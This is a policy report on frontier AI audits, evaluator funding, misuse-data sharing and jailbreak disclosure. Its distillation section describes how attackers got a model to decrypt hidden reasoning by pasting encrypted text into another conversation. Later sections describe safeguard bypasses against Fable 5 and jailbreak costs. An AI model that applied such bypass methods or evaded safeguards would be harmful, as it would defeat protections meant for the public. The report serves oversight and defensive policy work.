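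Suppose an auditor finds that a model is poor at designing biological weapons. At AAL-1, the auditor can say that the model it received did badly on its tests, but it has to trust the developer that customers will get the same model. At AAL-2, it might also read internal records and interview staff to check whether the company had seen better results. It would need AAL-4 to rule out a deliberately weakened copy and falsified records.

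Even honest companies make small changes to their models after testing. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card's summary didn't mention them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which could happen within days.

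Like AAL-2, METR's pilot covered companies instead of single models. But it probably falls short of AAL-2, because METR worked mostly from information the companies chose to supply, and the companies could leave the pilot at any time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new role. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors" could revoke the accreditation of firms that did poor work, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors in the United States. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they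 have an interest in creating demand, though they were also in a good position to see how current contracts fail.

### Whether companies act on the findings

Casper, Singh and colleagues examined what happens after evaluators publish, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They then narrowed these down:

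| Group | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific, proportionate and public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

A company's action counted as a response only if the company documented a specific change, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings received such a response. Policymakers cited or otherwise used a somewhat higher share, 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

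The 86% would include any flaw that a developer fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator, so it isn't the share of warnings that companies ignored. Confidential contracts probably make both kinds of fix more common. But 77 of the 179 significant findings, or 43%, would still have had no fix even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154. The study also covers only published reports, so it leaves out findings that a contract kept secret. Companies may have acted on some of those too, since evaluators often report problems in time for the developer to fix them before release.

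It isn't hard for a developer to document its response to outside reviewers. Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of whether a malicious user could fine-tune the models into something dangerous. OpenAI changed the tests in response to their advice, then published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. A contract could require a similar list within, say, 60 days of every evaluation.

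The study also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concluded that formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix would make companies respond more consistently. Evaluators cannot impose these procedures themselves, so contracts or law would have to require them.

### Fees from the developer

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and Google DeepMind also pays its testers. Both say that payment never depends on the results.

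Even if a developer promises to pay an evaluator whatever it reports, the prospect of future work can still bias the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 per test and expects to run four a year for a developer. If a harsh first report loses it the client, it still gets the first $500,000 but loses the $1.5 million it expected from the other three tests that year. The evaluator would know this even if the developer never made a threat.

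Evaluators still have good reasons to accept fees from developers. Fee income grows with the number of models that need testing, and the company that profits from a model pays to have it checked. Manufacturers have long paid laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products, and Fathom puts the worldwide market for testing, inspection and certification at more than $400 billion. These industries have accreditors that assess the testing firms, but AI has no equivalent. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work.

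Financial auditing also had rules, but they did not prevent the Enron scandal. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research showing that such incentives bias auditors' findings in management's favor.

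The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Under this system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly placed some factories in a scheme that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in the new scheme were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the scheme changed several things at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the central pool alone. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than an evaluator's judgment about whether an AI model is scheming.

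### Pooled funds and donations

Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund for AI evaluations. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At that rate, a company spending $19 billion would pay $9.5 million and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. After a set period with one company, evaluators would rotate to another.

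Paying evaluators from a pooled industry fund would remove their reason to please a particular client. The fund would still depend on the industry as a whole, and companies that disliked its choices could reduce their contributions. Developers could also free-ride, because one that paid nothing would still benefit from public confidence in AI. The fund could hire an evaluator but couldn't make a developer open its model, so companies would have to promise access as well as money. Rotating evaluators is a good idea in principle, but there are so few that a developer's next one may already be testing its models.

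Evaluators can avoid industry money altogether by relying on donations. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier developers' employees. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and AISI. This funding lets METR choose its own research, but Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. Donors may also lose interest or have their own views about AI.

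METR accepts large amounts of free model use from developers. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as something the evaluator controls for as long as it lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

Independent funding doesn't give an evaluator independent access to models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR has therefore worked without the developer's cooperation mainly where it didn't need permission to get the model.

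A mixture seems better than any of the three alone. Developers could pay into a pool for routine testing of every major release, where the amount of work is predictable. Donors could fund evaluators to investigate what companies would rather not commission.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies signed a safety accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had four commitments and no dates. On December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists as follows:

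| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

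The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six.

The timetable favors a quick choice of auditor. The companies had 19 working days to find one between the announcement and the deadline, unless they started looking in September. The EU's code suggests keeping a public call for evaluators open for 20. The internal standards are due a month after the auditor starts, so the auditor may have little to audit against at first. The board committee is due to meet by the end of January, probably before the auditor has found much.

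The list of deadlines doesn't define an auditor, set the scope of the work or require anyone to publish the results. Europe hasn't settled the definition of an auditor either. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought experts' views on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be under its code.

A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 for an AAL-1 audit by a firm it chose, on terms like those OpenAI published in 2025. Under such terms, the auditor would need the company's permission to tell anyone what it found.

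## Sharing data on misuse

Evaluators can test what a model can do, but they need the developer's misuse data to learn what people try to do with it. The most useful records would also do the most harm if they leaked.

### Five grades of misuse data

Imagine a gang that uses a chatbot to write phishing emails to nurses. The developer notices and bans it. It could then tell outsiders about the gang at five levels of detail:

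| Grade | What the developer would share | What a leak could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregate counts | The number of accounts it banned for phishing that month | Almost nothing |
| Written case report | A description of how the gang worked | How the developer caught it, if the report is too specific |
| Account and network indicators | The gang's email addresses, payment details and IP addresses | Identities, including those of people the developer wrongly suspected |
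| Synthetic or redacted prompts | Imitations of the gang's prompts, or the real ones without names | Techniques that others could copy, and sometimes identities |
| Real conversations | Everything the gang typed and the model answered | Private information and harmful outputs |

Evaluators can use counts of banned accounts to decide where to look. If a developer bans 50 times as many accounts for phishing as for malware, an evaluator with two weeks might spend more of that time on phishing. Counts from different companies are hard to compare, though. A developer that banned 340 accounts may have fewer criminals among its users than one that banned 3,400, or it may be worse at finding them.

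Case reports give red teams tactics to imitate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes accounts that wrote and translated posts for Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media channel. The accounts also seem to have supplied a wider network on X and Telegram that had no visible link to Rybar. Across the operations OpenAI described, some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. An evaluator who tested only how persuasive a model's posts were would miss whatever caused that difference.

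Account and network indicators mostly help companies that have users of their own. Another developer, or a safeguard builder that screens traffic for many small apps, can search accounts for the gang's payment card, but an evaluator has no accounts to search. Indicators can also mislead. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, the people behind those accounts used VPNs, which route traffic through someone else's server. A company that blocked the server's address would also block the VPN's other customers.

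Safeguard builders can use synthetic prompts to train classifiers, and evaluators can use them to build tests. Vendors already write such prompts from their own expertise. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages, paid Nemesys Insights to develop about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). At the time of the report, Nemesys had not released them because their hazards were still under review. A vendor working alone can't know whether real offenders ask in the same way. A developer could tell the vendor how closely its prompts resemble those the developer's own systems flag, without handing over any records.

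Redacted prompts can still reveal who wrote them, because people can be identified by what they ask. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at The New York Times soon used the searches to track down a 62-year-old woman in Georgia. People tell chatbots much more than they tell search engines, which can make their prompts easier to trace.

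Real conversations are the most useful grade of data because they show how an attempt at misuse develops. An offender may ask 20 questions that each look innocent, and a classifier that screens one prompt at a time would pass them all. An outsider with the whole conversation can train a classifier on the full sequence. They can also check whether the developer was right to flag the conversation, which the other four grades don't allow.

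### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The forum's six members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about frontier AI risks. Before that, the forum had arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published, and about OpenAI's threat reports. It spent a year working out the scope and the legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories:

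- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be responsible, how the attack works and its technical indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

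These categories leave out much ordinary misuse. The phishing gang may have paid for its accounts and never needed a jailbreak, in which case it was a threat to nurses but not to the model. The forum also says it designed the agreement for major risks to national security and public safety. A member that banned the gang could share any jailbreak the gang used, but the agreement might not clearly allow it to share the gang's email addresses.

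Members can use what they receive in nine ways, which the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026:

| Permitted use | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Threat detection and security | Improving detection, collecting indicators and profiling attackers |
| Safe development of models | Fixing known safety gaps in training, including with synthetic data |
| Incident response | Planning countermeasures to particular threats in advance |
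| Model evaluations | Building benchmarks and red-teaming exercises for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthening defenses against known attacks |
| Safety research | Promoting responsible development and enabling independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Writing internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Finding unusual behavior, unauthorized access or potential misuse |
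| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing gaps in the recipient's own systems |

The forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it hasn't explained how they work. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce it.

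In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* listed the security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols that members had shared in the first year. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, such as a question about how a virus spreads, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Three months later, the forum said that the sharing had led to concrete improvements across its members, but gave no example.

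The Frontier Model Forum has published no figures on how much its members share or what effect the sharing has, so outsiders cannot check either. There are none in its annual report or in the three updates listed on its standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, the latest from May 2026. Members might exchange jailbreaks every day or a few documents a year. The forum has not announced a minimum contribution like the Cyber Threat Alliance's, so one company may be supplying most of the material. It also has no inspector general to count what members share, as CISA's automated feed does.

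### Why safety vendors are outside it

To join the forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It also needs a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute. Gray Swan and SecureBio, which test models, would not meet the first requirement. The forum's fund pays some vendors, and SecureBio used money from it to build a 322-question test of whether a model can help with laboratory work on viruses. So vendors can get money through the forum to write tests, but they can't get members' records of what people ask their models.

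The forum plans to pilot sharing with other frontier developers first. It also plans to explore sharing with governments and to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish, which might benefit vendors. In 2025, the forum proposed dividing the results of biological safety tests into information for the public, information for trusted expert networks, and information that stays private. A similar middle tier for misuse data could include vetted vendors.

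In August 2026, more than 120 organizations in an alliance led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and near misses. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the draft calls for independent governance by people from across the field, so that no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE might also publish detection rules and reusable tests. However, it mainly covers AI systems that fail or break out of their limits, so a conversation in which a model helps a criminal may not count as an incident.

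### Joint work against distillation

Developers have cooperated most visibly against unauthorized distillation, which hurts them directly. In this kind of misuse, a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect it. US authorities estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Developers don't bear the losses of phishing victims, so their cooperation on distillation is weak evidence that they will share information as readily when other people are harmed.

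Developers argue that distillation is also a safety problem, because the copy may not inherit the original's safeguards. ASIS International quotes a memo in which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Chinese distillation campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the signs of misuse in unusual detail. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The signs included matching IP addresses, shared payment methods, and accounts that sent requests in sync. In some cases, other companies confirmed the attribution because they had seen the same actors on their own services.

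Individually, the prompts looked ordinary. One example, which approximated the real ones, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A few of these prompts would not help an outside classifier builder much, because the evidence was in their number and timing.

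OpenAI's case from the summer of 2026 is a stronger example of the same problem. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw low-level activity on July 1, then 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. Those users sent an average of four prompts each, compared with nearly 700 exchanges per account in Anthropic's case. No sensible limit on individual users would catch someone who sent four prompts. By July 28, when OpenAI shut the campaign down, it had found 15,000 suspicious users.

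The operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI sends to users only in encrypted form. They copied the encrypted text from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that nobody broke the encryption or got into a database. OpenAI fixed the bug, said that other companies' models had the same weakness, and shared information with the forum and similar groups.

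Sharing the method was useful regardless of who was responsible, because the other companies could check their own models for the bug. OpenAI's attribution is harder to use because the company published no evidence for it. It said that people working for Moonshot AI were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but told Johnson that it was withholding details for security reasons. OpenAI announced the case on September 30, nine weeks after shutting the campaign down. Forum members may have been told earlier and in more detail, but safety vendors had only the announcement.

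OpenAI published more about its defenses in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It had been banning thousands of accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). It often removed whole networks at once. Those numbers look less decisive beside Anthropic's report of a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced the ones it lost. These networks also mix distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so a developer that acted on a rival's list of addresses without checking could ban people who had only bought cheap access from a reseller.

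To test the hidden reasoning's value for training, OpenAI also trained copies of the same smaller model on either the exact reasoning or the summaries and answers that users see. 新智元 reports that the copies trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. The evaluator METR got raw reasoning from OpenAI to check for cheating, and a leak of such records would help a rival more than a leak of ordinary answers.

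### How companies share abuse and terrorist images

Companies already share signals about material too harmful to circulate. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, gives companies lists of hashes made from known images of child sexual abuse. A company computes the hash of each uploaded image and checks it against the lists, so it doesn't need to hold the known images.

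Cropping or recompressing an image would defeat an ordinary hash, so these systems use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture does. PDQ, a method that Facebook released in 2019, works roughly as follows:

1. It shrinks the image to 64 by 64 shades of gray.
2. It measures the broad patterns of light and dark and ignores fine detail.
3. It records 256 of those measurements as a 1 or a 0, depending on whether each is above the median.

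Software compares two images by counting how many of the 256 digits differ. Unrelated images differ in about 128 by chance, and a company might treat 31 or fewer differences as a match. A resized copy usually falls well under that limit.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube began sharing hashes of terrorist propaganda in 2016, and a year later they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). The 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch showed that even a video everyone is looking for is hard to stop. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but the other 300,000 got onto the site first. It also found more than 800 visually distinct versions and added their hashes to the shared database.

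GIFCT members see hashes from other companies but not the images behind them. A member that gets a wrong hash can discover the mistake only when a matching image turns up on its own service. One bad entry can block harmless material on many services, much as doctored samples led antivirus products to block harmless files. NCMEC avoids some of these mistakes because its analysts can look at the originals. No AI body does similar work for misuse data.

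Lantern, which an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, is a closer model for AI. Participating companies share signals about people who abuse children online, including usernames, email addresses and keywords as well as hashes. A signal only gives a company reason to investigate, and the company must find a violation of its own rules before it acts. In the pilot, the file-storage company MEGA shared web addresses that it had already removed, and Meta's investigation led it to take down more than 10,000 accounts and pages. The Tech Coalition publishes yearly totals of the signals and the resulting enforcement, and the Frontier Model Forum could do the same without revealing any signal.

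Developers could share account indicators for phishing gangs and would-be poisoners in the same way. Hashing the email addresses would give only limited protection, because a recipient can hash a long list of known addresses and look for matches. A better method is private set intersection, in which each company scrambles its own list with a secret key, swaps lists with the other company, and scrambles the list it receives with the same key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so an address on both lists ends up as the same string. Each company can learn which addresses they have in common and little else.

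### Why fingerprints fail on reworded prompts

Someone who trades in an abusive image wants that image, so every copy has to look much the same. Someone who misuses a chatbot only wants the answer, and can ask for it in any words. Consider three prompts:

| Prompt | Harmful? | Words shared with the first prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write an email telling nurses their password expires today | Yes | All |
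| Draft a note warning hospital staff that their login stops working tonight | Yes | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Write an email telling nurses their parking expires today | No | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Each percentage is the number of words the two prompts share divided by the number of different words across both. A fuzzy fingerprint based on overlapping words would flag the harmless email about parking and miss the reworded attack. An exact hash would match neither. Attackers can use a language model to produce a thousand reworded versions in a few minutes.

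Fingerprints still work when people copy text. Many users paste jailbreaks from public forums word for word, and operators of large automated campaigns often reuse a template. A shared list of fingerprints would catch these cases easily, but catching more careful offenders would take other methods. Fingerprints also miss newly generated abuse images, which match nothing on NCMEC's list.

### What could replace them

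An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two phishing prompts above would probably have similar embeddings. A developer could share the embeddings of prompts it had caught, and other companies could search their own traffic for similar ones, as long as they all used the same embedding model. Because embeddings capture what someone asked for much better than why, these searches would also flag many innocent people. For example, a hospital's security team might write nearly the same phishing email to train its staff.

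Embeddings also protect privacy poorly. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell recovered 92% of short passages word for word from their embeddings alone. Image hashes contain much less information, yet in 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye turned hashes from Microsoft's PhotoDNA back into blurry but recognizable pictures. A developer should therefore protect the embeddings of real prompts almost as carefully as the prompts themselves.

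Another approach is to train a classifier on the real conversations and share only the classifier. It can learn to recognize the same purpose in different wordings, and a vendor could test or improve it without reading anyone's messages. But it may raise too many false alarms when misuse is rare. If a service received 100 million prompts a day and 1,000 of them sought help with a weapon, a classifier that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise about 101,000 alarms a day. Only 990 of them, about 1 in 100, would be real. The company would need people or a second model to check the alarms.

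A shared classifier can also leak its training data. Models sometimes memorize parts of that data, and an attacker can test whether a particular text was probably included. The more practical danger is that an offender who gets a copy can keep trying prompts on it, without risking a ban, until one gets through. Vendors could instead use the classifier through a controlled interface, but then its owner would see every prompt they sent.

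In the third replacement, the developer keeps the conversations. A vendor sends a question or a detection tool, and the developer runs it on its own records and returns only the result. A biosecurity group could ask how many accounts had sought help with a certain toxin, or how many flagged conversations its new detector had caught. Anthropic has already built a similar system, Clio, for its own analysts. Claude summarizes conversations without identifying details, the software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups with enough users in them. Anthropic has used Clio to find networks of accounts whose individual messages looked harmless.

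Even a count can reveal a person. If 12 accounts asked about the toxin and 11 of them were outside Iceland, then one user in Iceland did. Differential privacy guards against this by adding a random error to every answer, large enough to limit how much one person's presence can change the odds of any result. For a count of accounts, the average size of the error is 1/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. At *ε* = 0.5 the answers are off by two on average, so the vendor can infer little from a difference of one. The developer must also limit how often the vendor can ask, since averaging 100 answers to the same question would remove most of the error.

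An error of two doesn't matter in a count of 12,000 phishing accounts, but it makes a count of three people who asked how to grow a pathogen useless. The most serious misuse is also the rarest, so protecting privacy by adding error to counts works worst where a biosecurity group most needs an accurate answer. For those few cases, the group would probably have to send a vetted expert to read the conversations on the developer's premises, to the extent privacy law allows. The vendor also has to trust the developer, which runs the queries and could leave out embarrassing records without the vendor knowing.

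## Reporting jailbreaks and other model flaws

Outsiders have to ask developers for misuse data, but when they find a jailbreak, they hold the dangerous information and need a safe way to tell the developer, and perhaps its competitors. Software researchers faced this problem decades ago, and AI companies have adopted only part of their solution.

### How software settled on coordinated disclosure

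In November 1988, a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US government responded by funding an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its coordination center, CERT/CC, still takes reports of software vulnerabilities, works on fixes with every affected company, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out.

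Security researchers and software companies argued for years about when a flaw should become public. Many companies ignored private reports, and some threatened the people who sent them. Some researchers therefore posted full details on public mailing lists, which forced companies to act but also gave attackers the information they needed to exploit the flaws.

Coordinated disclosure gives software makers a deadline to fix a flaw before it becomes public. CERT/CC normally publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days.

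A neutral coordinator is most useful when one flaw affects many companies. Suppose 30 companies build the same faulty code into their products. If the finder tells only one of them, that company's patch may show attackers how to break into the other 29 companies' products. CERT/CC can tell all 30 on the same day under one embargo, and none of them can suppress the finding. But contributors have to trust the coordinator to keep secrets, and Next Generation Software Services stopped trusting CERT in 2003.

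Some software companies have since moved away from this compromise. They run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, but require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with no end date. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave think AI companies have copied this newer practice instead of the older one.

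### Where a jailbreak report can go

Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the routes open to outsiders in August 2026. Two of them cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:

| Company | Where a report can go | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | CBRN bounty | Researchers must apply and sign an NDA |
| Anthropic | CBRN bounty | Researchers must apply and sign an NDA |
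| Anthropic | Open channel for cyber jailbreaks | Covers only Fable 5, and pays nothing |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No way to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A safety email address | Only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report |
| Meta | None that they found | Excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program |

The NDAs for the two CBRN bounties are broad. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without its consent. OpenAI's NDA applies to all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models and reports it to one, the terms don't clearly allow them to tell the other company.

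A company that receives a report of a flaw can share it with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum. But SpaceXAI isn't a member, and whoever found the flaw has no way to check whether anyone else received the report.

Anthropic's open channel is much closer to the older software norm. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without an NDA, publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic confirms that the channel runs through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform, and accepts reports of potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company has previously warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market, and the open channel does little to reduce that risk because it is unpaid.

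Google's vulnerability program excludes some jailbreaks but not all. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google's program accepts three of the four types of prompt attack that Google defines, and sends content violations to other channels. So the program would probably accept a report about a prompt that exposes another user's data, but not a report about a prompt that gets weapon instructions out of Gemini.

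Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those other channels. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report. They can also fill in a legal form explaining why the content is unlawful in their country, but Google warns on the form that it may take no action. In both cases, Google would learn about one bad answer but not about the method that produced it.

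OpenAI also has a general form for reporting harmful content. Longpre and colleagues found no provision in it for public disclosure or coordination with other organizations. Of the 12 systems, nine allowed public disclosure and only three let reporters stay anonymous. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

Even vendors with good contacts can't be sure that developers will fix the flaws they report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act.

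Some researchers have given up on the official routes. When OpenAI ran a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that the NDA silenced participants and left them no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. One said the work was well within their interests but that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Other jailbreakers post their findings on X, so an NDA meant to keep findings private can lead researchers to publish them instead.

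### The companies' reasons

Companies have good reason to demand secrecy until a jailbreak is fixed, since anyone could use it as soon as it was published. They can also argue for keeping jailbreaks secret longer than software flaws, because a recipe for a weapon stays dangerous after the model stops giving it out, and the same method may still work on a competitor's model.

That argument is a reason to keep the prompts and outputs secret, but not to permanently bar researchers from saying that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that keeps the full prompts and harmful outputs secret but lets researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. It would also let them tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak.

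They suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about CBRN ones because of outside pressure, not because the risks differ. The timing supports this suspicion, since Anthropic announced the open channel on the day the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5. But there is also a safety argument for treating the two differently. Unlike weapon recipes, instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose much of their value once people install the patch.

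Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 report is evidence that individual jailbreaks can be fixed quickly, contrary to Google's argument that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. Within 18 days of the export controls, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That would be well within CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline, though few companies work under such pressure.

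Google has a stronger case about the underlying weakness. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. But software companies still accept reports of individual bugs, even though programmers will always make mistakes.

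The companies with the worst reporting channels may also need them most. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found that the costs differed more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak. Four models are a small sample, and the ranking depends on who is attacking, since AISI broke Fable 5 within hours. Still, a company whose model is cheap to jailbreak is likely to have many jailbreaks for outsiders to report.

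### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the US government the release date several times, and the government had not objected. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with much stronger safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

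That week, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. So far, this was ordinary coordinated disclosure, except that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios instead reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

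Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat. An Anthropic source told Axios that the officials gave no further details. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls, which required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

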